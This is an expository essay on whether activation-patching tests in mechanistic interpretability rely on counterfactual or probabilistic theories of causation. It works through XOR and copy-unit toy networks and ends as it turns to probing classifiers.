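# Do causal tests of neural network components rest on counterfactuals or on probabilities?

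## How component tests work, and two theories of what a cause is

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of this research concerns language models, which pass a piece of text, the prompt, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer yields a score, or logit, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Researchers want to know which parts of the network are responsible for some behaviour. Reading the activations is not enough, because an activation can rise and fall with a behaviour without contributing to it. Researchers therefore intervene by overwriting the activation of one part, letting the rest of the computation run, and looking at the output.

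If changing a part of a network changes the output, researchers say that the part is a cause of the behaviour, but it is less clear what this claim commits them to. On one view, it means that the output would have been different had the part been in a different state. On another, a cause changes the probability of its effect, and no other variable accounts for that change. Both views come from philosophy, and the question is which of them, if either, a test on a network needs.

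### A patching test, step by step

A component is any part of a network whose activation a researcher can read and replace. It may be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones), the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. The standard test on a component is activation patching, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains with subject-verb agreement. English speakers expect "is" after "The manager" and "are" after "The managers". "The manager" is the clean input, which produces the behaviour under study. "The managers" is the corrupted input, which differs from the clean input only in the feature of interest.

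The experimenter tracks one number, the logit difference, which here is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Suppose it is +4 for "The manager" and −3 for "The managers" (both figures are invented), and the component being tested is one attention head at the noun. The test then goes as follows.

1. Run the network on "The managers" and store the head's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the logit difference, +4.
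3. Run it on "The manager" again. When the computation reaches the head, discard the value that the head has just produced and put the stored one in its place. Every later layer computes as usual from there.
4. Record the new logit difference, say +1, and subtract.

The drop of 3 is the noising effect, the damage that a corrupted activation does in the clean run. The reverse test inserts the head's activation from "The manager" into the run on "The managers". If the logit difference then rises from −3 to −2, the denoising effect is 1. The two effects would be equal in a network that simply added up the contributions of its parts. They differ when the head's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the network. The noising effect minus the denoising effect, here 2, is called the interaction and measures how strong that dependence is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and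 interpret activation patching*, treat noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

The second prompt determines which components the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out those that deal with the language. The test misses components that treat both prompts alike. In the manager example, these would include any component that detects that a verb is due, since that is true of both prompts.

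Ablation is a blunter test than patching. The experimenter replaces the activation with a value meant to remove its information: zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a random input. Heimersheim and Nanda call the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. They prefer matched prompts to either, partly because a prompt conveys many things and an ablated activation may matter for any of them. For measuring the effect, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference because it gives fine control over what the test localises and can detect components that work against the right answer.

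### A causal model whose every equation is known

Causal claims about people or economies rest on models that somebody had to guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the common format, the structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables and an equation for each. Some variables take their values from outside the model. The equation for each of the others gives its value as a function of the variables that directly influence it. An epidemiologist who writes such equations is proposing a hypothesis, and someone else may propose another.

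A neural network's equations are known because they are the program. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write a network with L layers as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where x is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ the activations at layer l, and a⁽ᴸ⁾ the output. As a causal model, the network has one external variable, the prompt, and an exact equation for every other variable. Mueller therefore calls neural networks complete causal graphs. Unlike epidemiologists, researchers studying a network don't have to wonder whether a hidden variable outside the model is producing a correlation. But a model may have billions of these equations, and the hard part of interpretability is to find the few that matter for a behaviour and describe them in terms a person can follow.

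Patching has an exact counterpart in this format. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and leaves all other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this a surgical intervention, and step 3 above performs one on the head.

Nothing on the right-hand side of those equations is random. The same weights and prompt give the same logits every time, apart from small rounding differences across hardware. A forward pass, which is a single run from prompt to logits, is deterministic in this sense, and probability can enter in only two places.

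One is the choice of prompts. A researcher rarely tests one pair; she tests some hundreds, and the input distribution is that set of prompts with their frequencies. Across the set, the head's activation varies and so does the output, and it makes sense to ask how probable one is given the other. The probabilities here belong to the sample of prompts. (A researcher who ablates with random noise adds some chance of her own, but that too is a feature of the experiment, and the network would run without it.)

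The other is the last step of text generation. The network converts its logits into a probability for each token, and a separate procedure draws a token at random from that distribution. Chance enters this step only in the draw. If a patch lowers the probability of "is" from 0.7 to 0.4, both figures are fixed outputs of a deterministic calculation, though the change may look like a probabilistic effect.

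### The counterfactual account

The classic statement of the counterfactual theory is David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which builds on Hume's remark that a cause is an object without which a second object would never have existed. Lewis first gives truth conditions for sentences about what would have happened. "If A were true, C would be true" holds, roughly, when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. An event e then depends causally on a distinct event c when two such conditionals hold: if c had occurred, e would have occurred, and if c had not occurred, e would not have. When both events actually happened, the first conditional is automatically true, so e depends on c if and only if, in Lewis's words, "if c had not been, e never had existed".

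Lewis argues that dependence of this kind is enough for causation, but that causation does not require it. In the usual counterexample, one assassin shoots a dictator, and a second sees this and does not shoot, but would have if the first had not. The death does not depend on the first assassin's decision, yet that decision plainly caused it. Lewis accounts for this through the steps in between. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's having taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to shoot. A causal chain is a series of events in which each depends on the one before, and Lewis defines a cause of e as any event from which a chain leads to e, so the first event in a chain causes the last even when the last does not depend on it.

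Lewis's theory applies to particular events under deterministic laws, and he says explicitly that it is not an analysis of general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The theory therefore fits one forward pass on one prompt well, but it is not enough to support a claim about what a head does in general.

The other concerns what stays the same when we suppose a change. Lewis thinks that if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. His rule is to keep the past as it happened and make a small local change just before the event in question. Without this rule, every effect would count as a cause of its own causes. Patching follows the same rule. In the patched run, the head carries its plural value, but the prompt is still "The manager" rather than "The managers". Every activation upstream of the head is unchanged,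 and only the head is inconsistent with them.

Structural equations put the account in a form short enough to compute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a variable Y counterfactually depends on X if X has the actual value x, Y has the actual value y, and there are other values x′ and y′ such that replacing the equation for X with X = x′ yields Y = y′. The equations replace the vague notion of similarity between worlds. In the manager example, X is the head, x′ is its stored plural value, and Y is the logit difference, with y = +4 and y′ = +1. The logit difference therefore counterfactually depends on the head.

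The definition is easy to satisfy, because it requires only one alternative value that changes the output at all, and in a large network most components upstream of the logits will have one. A patching result is informative because of the size of the effect and because x′ is the value the head takes when the subject is plural. Mueller notes that researchers commonly count a component as a cause only if its effect exceeds a threshold, and that this threshold is arbitrary. The theory of causation provides no basis for choosing it.

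### The probabilistic account

Smoking causes lung cancer, though many smokers never get it. Examples like this led a number of philosophers in the second half of the twentieth century to define causes by what they do to probabilities. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) sets out before its refinements, the definition is that C causes E if and only if

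P(E | C) > P(E | not-C),

that is, if the effect is more probable given the cause than given its absence. This condition is probability-raising. It cannot be the whole story. For one thing it is symmetric: if C raises the probability of E, then E raises the probability of C.

The barometer is again the standard problem. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings a storm. Suppose the pressure falls on one day in five. On those days, the mercury drops 90 per cent of the time and a storm follows 80 per cent of the time. On other days, each happens 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the mercury and the storm are independent given the pressure. Then the probability of a storm is about 58 per cent on days when the mercury drops and about 12 per cent on days when it does not. A drop in the mercury therefore raises the probability of a storm nearly fivefold, even though it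 plays no part in causing the storm.

Hans Reichenbach's remedy, published in 1956, was screening off. C screens A off from E when P(E | A and C) = P(E | C), which means that once C is known, learning A doesn't change the probability of E. On days when the pressure falls, the chance of a storm is 80 per cent whether the mercury drops or not, so the pressure screens the mercury off from the storm. Reichenbach defined C as a cause of E if C comes before E, C raises the probability of E, and no other event, earlier than C or simultaneous with it, screens C off from E. Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970. The restriction on the other event's timing keeps the definition from excluding indirect causes. Tar in the lungs may screen smoking off from cancer, but the tar comes after the smoking and is part of how smoking causes cancer.

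A common cause can also hide a real effect. Suppose that most smokers live in the country, and that city air causes more lung cancer than tobacco does. Smokers as a group might then have lower rates of lung cancer than non-smokers, even though they have higher rates both in the country and in the city. Nancy Cartwright concluded in 1979 that a cause C must raise the probability of its effect E in every background context. A context specifies whether each other cause of E is present or absent, leaving out those that C itself brings about. Her definition correctly counts smoking as a cause of cancer in this example, but listing the contexts requires already knowing a good deal about what causes what. The definition therefore no longer explains causation in terms of probability alone.

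John Dupré objected in 1984 to Cartwright's requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every context. He argued that a rare gene which made smoking protective would not lead anybody to deny that smoking causes cancer. He proposed averaging the effect over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs, which is roughly what a randomised trial measures. Interpretability researchers mostly do the same when they report a mean patching effect over a set of prompts. A head can pass that test even if it has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some of the prompts, but it would not count as a cause under Cartwright's condition.

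These definitions have a more basic problem when applied literally to a forward pass. The prompt comes before every activation and determines all of them. Once we know that the prompt is "The manager", learning the head's activation adds no information, so the prompt screens the head off from the output. The same is true of every other component, so on the Reichenbach-Suppes definition no component would be a cause of anything. Cartwright's contexts do not help if they fix the prompt. The head then never has its plural value in an ordinary run, and the probability of "is" given that value is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. A defender of the probabilistic account can describe the events more coarsely, for instance as "singular subject" rather than as a full prompt. Or she can give the head a value that the prompt would not have given it, which means adding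 interventions to the theory.

### Probabilities under intervention

The second route is the one that most of the field of causal inference has taken. The encyclopedia's entry on probabilistic causation reports that causal modelling has largely supplanted the probability-raising theories. Its central notion is the interventional distribution, P(Y = y | do(X = x)): the probability that Y takes the value y when someone sets X to x from outside, as opposed to finding it there. Take the barometer once more. The ordinary joint distribution is a product of three factors,

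P(pressure) × P(mercury | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

Pushing the mercury down by hand removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of a storm is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and it is the same if one pushes the mercury up. The spurious difference between 58 and 12 per cent disappears without one having to find the variable that screens it off.

Some statisticians hold that this is all that causal inference requires. On their view, the head causes agreement if the distribution of outputs over a set of prompts depends on the value the head is set to. This implies nothing about what any particular run would have produced had the head been set differently. The best-known advocate is Philip Dawid, whose papers on the approach include "Causal inference without counterfactuals" (2000) and *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020).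 In an overview, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he calls his method philosophically and mathematically simpler than its rivals and says it needs only a very small extension to standard statistics, though he acknowledges that every other author in the field thinks as highly of their own method. This third position keeps the probabilities of Reichenbach and Suppes but gives up their aim of defining causes without mentioning interventions.

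Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, and each of the positions so far fits among them. Association questions are about how observing X changes the probability of Y. Intervention questions are about what happens to Y if one sets X. Counterfactual questions are about what Y would have been, in a case that has already happened, had X been different. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the matching formulas as P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(y_x | x′, y′). The last is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, in a case where one in fact observed x′ and y′. Pearl treats the three kinds as levels, with association the lowest and counterfactuals the highest. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he states that one can answer a question at a given level only with information from that level or a higher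 one.

Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to refusals, the cases where a model declines a harmful request. At the level of association, the question is whether some pattern of activation predicts refusal. At the level of intervention, it is whether setting the activations to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses over a set of prompts. At the third level, it is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that got past its safeguards. An average over prompts does not answer this last question, because it is about an individual run.

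According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, a structural causal model determines the answers at all three levels. A neural network is a complete model of this kind. A doctor cannot give the same patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, but an interpretability researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different activation as often as she likes. Researchers disagree about whether this means patching answers questions at the third level or only the second, and the first studies of gender bias sharpen the disagreement.

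### Where the question came from

In a 2024 paper for interpretability researchers, Mueller complains that the field "takes counterfactual theories of causality for granted". He means that researchers now call any method causal if it makes counterfactual interventions. He raises two difficulties for such methods, redundant causes and chains of dependence, and asks whether another theory would serve better. He considers regularity theories, inferential theories, the transfer of a conserved quantity, and the shortening of a description. He rejects some of these, leaves the others as suggestions, and concludes that counterfactual theories suffice if interpreted correctly. His main reason is that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a network, whereas philosophers and statisticians often turned to other theories because counterfactuals are hard to obtain from observation. The alternatives he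 considers do not include the theories of Reichenbach, Suppes and Cartwright, or Dawid's position.

The survey that Mueller wrote with a dozen others has made the counterfactual reading something like the official one. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, begin their definitions with Lewis, though the sentence that they print as a quotation from him is a paraphrase (a fair one). From there they go to the quantity that most patching studies report, the indirect effect of a component:

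IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x).

Here m is the measure, X the prompt, V the component, v its natural value and v′ the inserted one. The survey justifies the measure by appeal to counterfactual dependence, but the formula uses Pearl's notation for interventions, which belong to the level below counterfactuals. A follower of Dawid could therefore accept the formula and reject the survey's justification for it.

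Other recent work is just as divided in its language. *PatchLens* (2026) describes patching as setting an activation to the value "it would have taken under a different input", which is a counterfactual phrase. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) presents the same operation as an instance of Pearl's do. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests. One paper's example inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run, while the other two insert a clean activation into the corrupted run. But all three copy an activation from one run into another and measure what happens to the output, and either vocabulary fits either direction. So the disagreement over causation must be about something other than how to run the test.

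*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three assumptions behind activation patching. They differ in whether they affect what the test's result means or what a researcher can conclude from it. The first is that the measure reflects the property of interest, which the result needs in order to be meaningful at all. If the gap between "is" and "are" does not track agreement, the drop of 3 is not a measure of the head's effect on agreement. The second is that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. The head's effect is 3 whether or not other heads contribute, so a researcher needs this assumption only to claim that she has found the whole mechanism. The third, that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, concerns both meaning and conclusions. If such circuits do activate, the measurement is still accurate,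 but a small effect no longer implies that the head has a small role.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, adds further conditions, warning that a patch may move several correlated variables at once or put the network into a state that no real input produces. Both problems threaten the first part on any theory of causation, so they should worry a follower of Dawid as much as a believer in counterfactuals.

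The two theories differ over the second part. From the manager experiment, a researcher might say that on this prompt, had the head carried its plural value, the logit difference would have been +1 rather than +4. This is a claim about a single case, of the kind Lewis analysed. If she has run several hundred such pairs and the mean is the same, she might instead say that setting the head to its plural value lowers the logit difference by 3 on average over these prompts, which is a claim about an interventional distribution. She might also say that the head is how the network makes verbs agree with their subjects. Heimersheim and Nanda would object that a patching result holds only for the prompts tested, and Joshi and colleagues would object that an effect from intervening at a location does not show that the location is the mechanism.

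## A small network worked by hand under both accounts

A network with two binary inputs has only four possible runs, so one can list every activation, every probability and the result of every intervention, and compare the two accounts without estimating anything. In both networks below, the inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to take either value. Everything after the inputs is deterministic, so the probabilities come only from the choice of input.

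### Two units joined by XOR

In the first network, hidden unit H1 copies input X1 and hidden unit H2 copies input X2. The output Y is H1 XOR H2 ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when the two units differ and 0 when they agree.

| X1 | X2 | H1 | H2 | Y | Y after flipping H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

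Overwriting H1 with the opposite value changes the output every time. Y therefore counterfactually depends on H1 on all four inputs.

On the probabilistic account, by contrast, neither H1 nor H2 raises the probability that the output is 1. H1 is 1 in the last two rows, and the output is 1 in one of them. H1 is 0 in the first two rows, and the output is again 1 in one of them. So P(Y = 1 | H1 = 1) and P(Y = 1 | H1 = 0) are both one half. By symmetry, the same is true of H2.

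Cartwright's definition requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. H1 fails because it raises the probability of output 1 from 0 to 1 when H2 is held at 0 but lowers it from 1 to 0 when H2 is held at 1. It also fails the philosopher Brian Skyrms's weaker condition, which requires a cause to raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. Dupré's weighted average of the two changes is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

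Ellery Eells's 1991 taxonomy covers such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a factor that raises the probability of an effect in some contexts and lowers it in others is a mixed cause, and a mixed cause is still causally relevant. The entry treats relevance as the more basic notion. If that is right, XOR refutes only the stricter definitions. A researcher could not say that H1 promotes output 1, but could still say that H1 affects the output in a direction that depends on H2, which is a fair description of the unit on any theory.

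Averaging the results of interventions over all inputs also hides H1's effect. Setting H1 to 1 on every input makes the output 1 half the time, and so does setting it to 0. A follower of Dawid who compared only P(Y = 1 | do(H1 = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(H1 = 0)) would find no effect. She can find it by considering each input separately. On input (0, 0), setting H1 to 1 makes the output 1 with certainty, and setting H1 to 0 makes the output 0.

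In patching experiments, whether the effects cancel in this way depends on what the experimenter measures. If she records the change in the probability of output 1, she gets +1 on two inputs and −1 on the other two, for a mean effect of zero. If she records whether the output is still correct, the patch makes it wrong on all four. The logit difference between the correct token and an incorrect one works like the second measure, as long as she redefines "correct" for each prompt.

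### A copy with no connection to the output

The second network has one input, X1. Two hidden units, H1 and H3, copy it, and the output copies H1. H3 has no connection to the output.

In one of the two runs, X1, H1, H3 and Y are all 0, and in the other they are all 1. Each hidden unit raises the probability of output 1 from 0 to 1, so both count as causes under the probability-raising test. Screening off ought to remove the idle unit, H3, but each unit screens off the other, because once we know the value of one, learning the other tells us nothing new about the output. The two are simultaneous, so under the Reichenbach-Suppes definition each disqualifies the other. Interventions distinguish them, because flipping H1 flips the output on both inputs and flipping H3 never does.

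More observations would not help. If we treat the output as an unknown function of H1 and H3, the two runs fill in only two of the four cells in its truth table, with (0, 0) giving 0 and (1, 1) giving 1. The cells (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur. The four ways to fill them make the output a copy of H1, a copy of H3, H1 AND H3, or H1 OR H3. All four functions fit every run.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on a learner's error about interventions when it can only observe. If several models fit all the observations, the learner's worst-case expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between those models, however much data it has. Suppose the only interventions are flipping H1 and flipping H3. "Copies H1" and "copies H3" disagree about both, so the bound is one half,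 which is no better than guessing at random. Two interventions are enough to identify the correct model among the four candidates. When X1 is 0, flipping H1 reveals the output for (1, 0), and flipping H3 reveals it for (0, 1). The paper also proves that no method can guarantee to identify the model with fewer interventions, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of candidates.

In the same paper, Khanzadeh and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the experimenters edited single digits, however, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape 26 per cent of the time, the same rate at which labels based on hue disagreed with those based on shape. Interventions also have a limit, since the procedure the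 researchers propose guarantees its conclusion only if the true model is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning, and twenty further random interventions refuted 69 per cent of the conclusions.

The table below gives the verdicts for both networks. It omits H2 because H2's verdicts match H1's in the XOR network.

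| Test | XOR network: H1 | Copy network: H1 | Copy network: H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the unit changes the output (counterfactual dependence) | Yes, on 4 of 4 inputs | Yes, on 2 of 2 | No |
| The unit raises the probability of output 1 | No: ½ either way | Yes: from 0 to 1 | Yes: from 0 to 1 |
| Reichenbach-Suppes definition | No | No: X1 and H3 screen it off | No: X1 and H1 screen it off |
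| Cartwright's definition, inputs left out of the contexts | No: up if H2 = 0, down if H2 = 1 | Yes | Undefined |
| Setting the unit changes the probability of output 1, averaged over inputs | No: ½ either way | Yes: from 0 to 1 | No: ½ either way |
| The same, separately for each input | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth row supports Cartwright's account less than it appears to, because the verdicts depend on what the tester already believes. Cartwright's contexts hold fixed the other causes of the output. Someone who believes that H1 is the only hidden cause has no other hidden unit to hold fixed when testing H1, and gets a yes. When she tests H3, she has to hold H1 fixed, and then H3 cannot vary. Someone who started out believing that H3 was the only hidden cause would get the opposite verdicts, and the probabilities could not show that she was wrong.

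### Why the input screens off every hidden unit

The third row is "no" throughout for the same reason as with the prompt "The manager": the input fixes every hidden unit, and so screens it off from the output. In symbols, if input x gives a hidden unit H the value h, then

P(Y = y | X = x, H = h) = P(Y = y | X = x).

For any other value h′, the probability that one would want for comparison is undefined:

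P(Y = y | X = x, H = h′) = P(Y = y, X = x, H = h′) / P(X = x, H = h′) = 0/0.

The equation for screening off therefore holds for a unit that does all the work just as it does for one that does none.

Inputs can still satisfy the definition. In the XOR network, the event that the input is (0, 1) raises the probability of output 1 from one third to 1, and no earlier event could screen it off. Taken literally, the definition implies that the output has causes in the input but none in the hidden layer.

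Philosophers noticed the difficulty with deterministic causes long before researchers began patching neural networks. In his half of Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Elliott Sober takes some earlier criticisms by Germund Hesslow, Wesley Salmon and Richard Otte to show that the probabilistic theory needs extra assumptions. One is that the probabilities linking causes to effects must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because deterministic relationships leave some of the relevant probabilities undefined. Sober treats this assumption as a restriction on where the theory applies.

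How much such a restriction matters depends on how much causation is deterministic. Hesslow (1981), in *Causality and Determinism*, argued that contemporary science's concept of causation presupposes determinism, and that one needs deterministic assumptions to get from "smoking causes cancer" to a claim about an individual smoker. He was replying to Rosen's *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality*, which defended Suppes against Hesslow's earlier criticism. Papineau (1978) also kept the traditional view of causation as essentially deterministic, and asked how statistical data could then show what determines what. In medicine one can leave this dispute open, because unmeasured variation between patients always keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, but a forward pass has no such variation once the prompt is fixed.

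Computer scientists met the same problem in causal graphs, where arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. Their standard tool is d-separation, a rule for reading independences off the graph. Given a set Z of variables whose values we know, a path between two variables carries dependence if every variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and every other variable on the path is outside Z. If no path carries dependence, Z d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given Z.

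In the XOR network, an arrow runs directly from H1 to Y. Conditioning on both inputs does not block this path, because H1 is not in the conditioning set Z. So d-separation does not guarantee that H1 and Y are independent given the inputs, although they are. Geiger and Pearl (2013) add in *On the Logic of Causal Models* that a path is also blocked if Z determines the value of any variable on it. Their extended rule, ID-separation, blocks the path from H1 to Y because X1 determines H1.

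Shachter (2013), in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence*, finds such independences by redrawing the graph. (Both papers are reissues, and the originals date from 1988 and 1991.) When a variable is a deterministic function of its parents, he replaces the arrows leading out of it with arrows from its parents. In the redrawn XOR network, X1 and X2 feed the output directly, while H1 and H2 still receive arrows from the inputs but send none. This graph fits the same probabilities as the original, so observation cannot distinguish a network that computes XOR through its hidden layer from one that bypasses the layer and leaves H1 and H2 unused.

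### The Markov condition holds and faithfulness fails

Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually depend on two assumptions (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*). The causal Markov condition is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Faithfulness is the converse, that the only independences in the data are those that d-separation entails. The Markov condition lets a researcher infer some causal connection from a dependence, and faithfulness lets her infer from an independence that a connection is missing.

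Both small networks satisfy the Markov condition. Once we know the value of a hidden unit's parent, the unit is constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The same is true of the output given the units that feed it. The condition also holds for a language model if we treat the whole prompt as a single variable, but it would fail if we treated each token as a separate input with no arrows between them, since the words of a sentence are correlated.

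Both networks violate faithfulness. In the XOR network, H1 and the output are independent despite the arrow between them. In the copy network, they are independent given H3, which d-separation does not entail either. Sadeghi and Soo (2021) point out in *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* that one generally cannot test whether data are faithful to an unknown causal graph. We can check faithfulness here because we know the graph.

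Zhang and Spirtes, in *The three faces of faithfulness*, describe faithfulness as the requirement that independences follow from the causal structure, not from particular parameter values. The independence in the XOR network depends on such a value, because it holds only when X2 is 1 on half of the inputs. If X2 is 1 on 60 per cent of inputs, the probability of output 1 is 0.6 when H1 is 0 and 0.4 when H1 is 1, so H1 lowers it. If X2 is 1 on 40 per cent of inputs, H1 raises it. Only the input distribution differs between the three cases.

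People who defend faithfulness often say that such coincidences are extremely rare. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, cite results that unfaithful models have measure zero, meaning roughly that parameters drawn at random would almost never produce one, though they add that these results depend on somewhat arbitrary choices. This defence doesn't work against screening off by the input, whatever its merits for XOR. That independence survives any change to the input distribution or the weights, since a network with different weights is still deterministic. Casini and Baumgartner, in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, similarly argue that the relation between a mechanism and its parts produces deterministic dependencies, which make violations of the assumptions behind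 methods like the PC algorithm common.

Averin and colleagues illustrate unfaithfulness with a different kind of cancellation, in which A raises B, B raises C, and A also lowers C directly. With invented numbers, let B = 2A + noise and C = 3B − 6A + noise. The two routes from A to C cancel, so A and C are independent. Changing A would leave C unchanged on every run, so a counterfactual test would find no effect either. In the XOR network, H1 has only one route to the output, and flipping H1 has its full effect on every run. The effects cancel only when averaged over inputs.

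The copy network also violates the assumption that every combination of values has a positive probability. Causal discovery methods often use a rule called intersection, which here would let us infer from "the output is independent of H1 given H3" and "the output is independent of H3 given H1" that the output is independent of the pair. Both premises are true in the copy network, but the conclusion is false, since the pair fixes the output. Shachter notes that the rule is not valid in general, and that for probabilities it requires every joint probability to be strictly positive. One of Pearl's theorems has the same requirement. This theorem comes closer than any other result to what Reichenbach and Suppes wanted, because it shows that probabilities determine the causal graph uniquely if we know the time order, no common cause is hidden, and the graph satisfies the Markov condition with no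 superfluous arrows. The copy network meets these other conditions, but the theorem does not apply because H1 and H3 never differ, so combinations in which they differ have zero probability.

Scoring whole graphs by their fit to the data, instead of testing independences one at a time, does not help either. Li, Dai and colleagues find that such scoring, combined with an exhaustive search over graphs, can handle some of the problems that determinism creates. But in the copy network, the recorded values of H1 and H3 are identical, so exchanging the two names leaves the data unchanged. Any score based on the data must therefore be the same for both wirings.

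### Conditioning on less, conditioning on more, and adding noise

A defender of the probabilistic account might condition on something coarser than the whole input, so that the hidden unit can still vary. Conditioning on X2 alone works in the XOR network, because H1 then takes both values and the output changes with it. If she instead conditions on whether the two inputs agree, all the probabilities are still well defined, because H1 is 0 on one of the agreeing inputs and 1 on the other. But the output is 0 on both, so the agreement screens H1 off, and H1 again appears to have no effect. She has to know how the network is wired to know that X2 is the right thing to condition on.

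Coarse variables can also produce the opposite mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a cruder version of a common cause, such as "high" or "low", may not screen its effects off from each other. Suppose the copy network's input takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the researcher records only whether it is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). Among low inputs, the output is 1 half the time, but it is always 1 when H3 is 1. H3 therefore passes as a cause, though it still has no connection to the output. The same mistake is possible when a researcher conditions on "singular subject" and finds that a unit still predicts a language model's output.

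Lee and colleagues propose conditioning on sets of other variables. Their main example has three fair bits and an output that matches the parity of their sum nine times out of ten. The output is independent of each bit and of each pair, and depends on a bit only given the other two. Their method therefore looks for dependences that appear only given up to k other variables. XOR is the simplest case, with k equal to 1. The number of tests grows quickly. In a layer of 1,000 units, checking one unit against every pair of the others takes nearly half a million tests.

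This repair works for the XOR network if H1, H2 and the output are the only variables. If the inputs are included, it fails for every k, because conditioning on X1 makes H1 constant and conditioning on more variables can't make it vary again. In the copy network, the repair fails even without the input, because conditioning on H3 makes H1 constant, and H1 and H3 can't be distinguished unless H3 is in the conditioning set.

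The last repair is to make the units noisy. Suppose that in the copy network H1 and H3 each independently take the wrong value on 10 per cent of runs. Given that X1 is 1, H1 can now be 0 or 1 and the output matches it, so X1 no longer screens H1 off. H3 still raises the probability of output 1 from 0.18 to 0.82, but given that X1 is 1, that probability is 0.9 whatever value H3 takes. X1 therefore screens H3 off, and the Reichenbach-Suppes definition classifies both units correctly.

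Noise helps less with the XOR network. If H1 and H2 are each wrong on 10 per cent of runs, H1 affects the probability of output 1 given the input. It raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 on input (0, 0) and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 on input (0, 1). Averaged over the inputs, the probability is still one half whatever H1 is. The parity example of Lee and colleagues is also noisy, and its independences are exact. *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm* gives two ways faithfulness can fail: cancelling pathways and certain deterministic relations. Noisy XOR seems to fit neither, since H1 has only one pathway to the output and the network is not deterministic.

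Adding noise is also an intervention. The noisy probabilities are informative because H1 sometimes takes a value that its input did not give it, for reasons unconnected with anything else in the network, as when an experimenter assigns treatments at random. The noise has to be independent for each unit, because a disturbance that always flipped H1 and H3 together would leave them indistinguishable, whatever its size. The probabilities also belong to an altered network. With 10 per cent noise, the copy network gives the wrong output on 10 per cent of runs and the XOR network on 18 per cent. In the XOR network, the effect of H1, given the input, is 0.8, compared with 1 in the original. Reducing the noise brings the effect back towards 1. With no noise, the conditional probability is 0/0 again, but the experimenter can still set H1 by hand and read off the output.

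## Probes that find information the network does not use

Unit H3 in the copy network tracks the output perfectly but contributes nothing to it. Researchers who probe language models risk mistaking such a unit for one that the network uses. They record a trained network's activations on thousands of sentences and label each sentence with some property, such as the tense of its main verb. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does much better on new sentences than always guessing the most common label, the researchers conclude that the activations encode the property.

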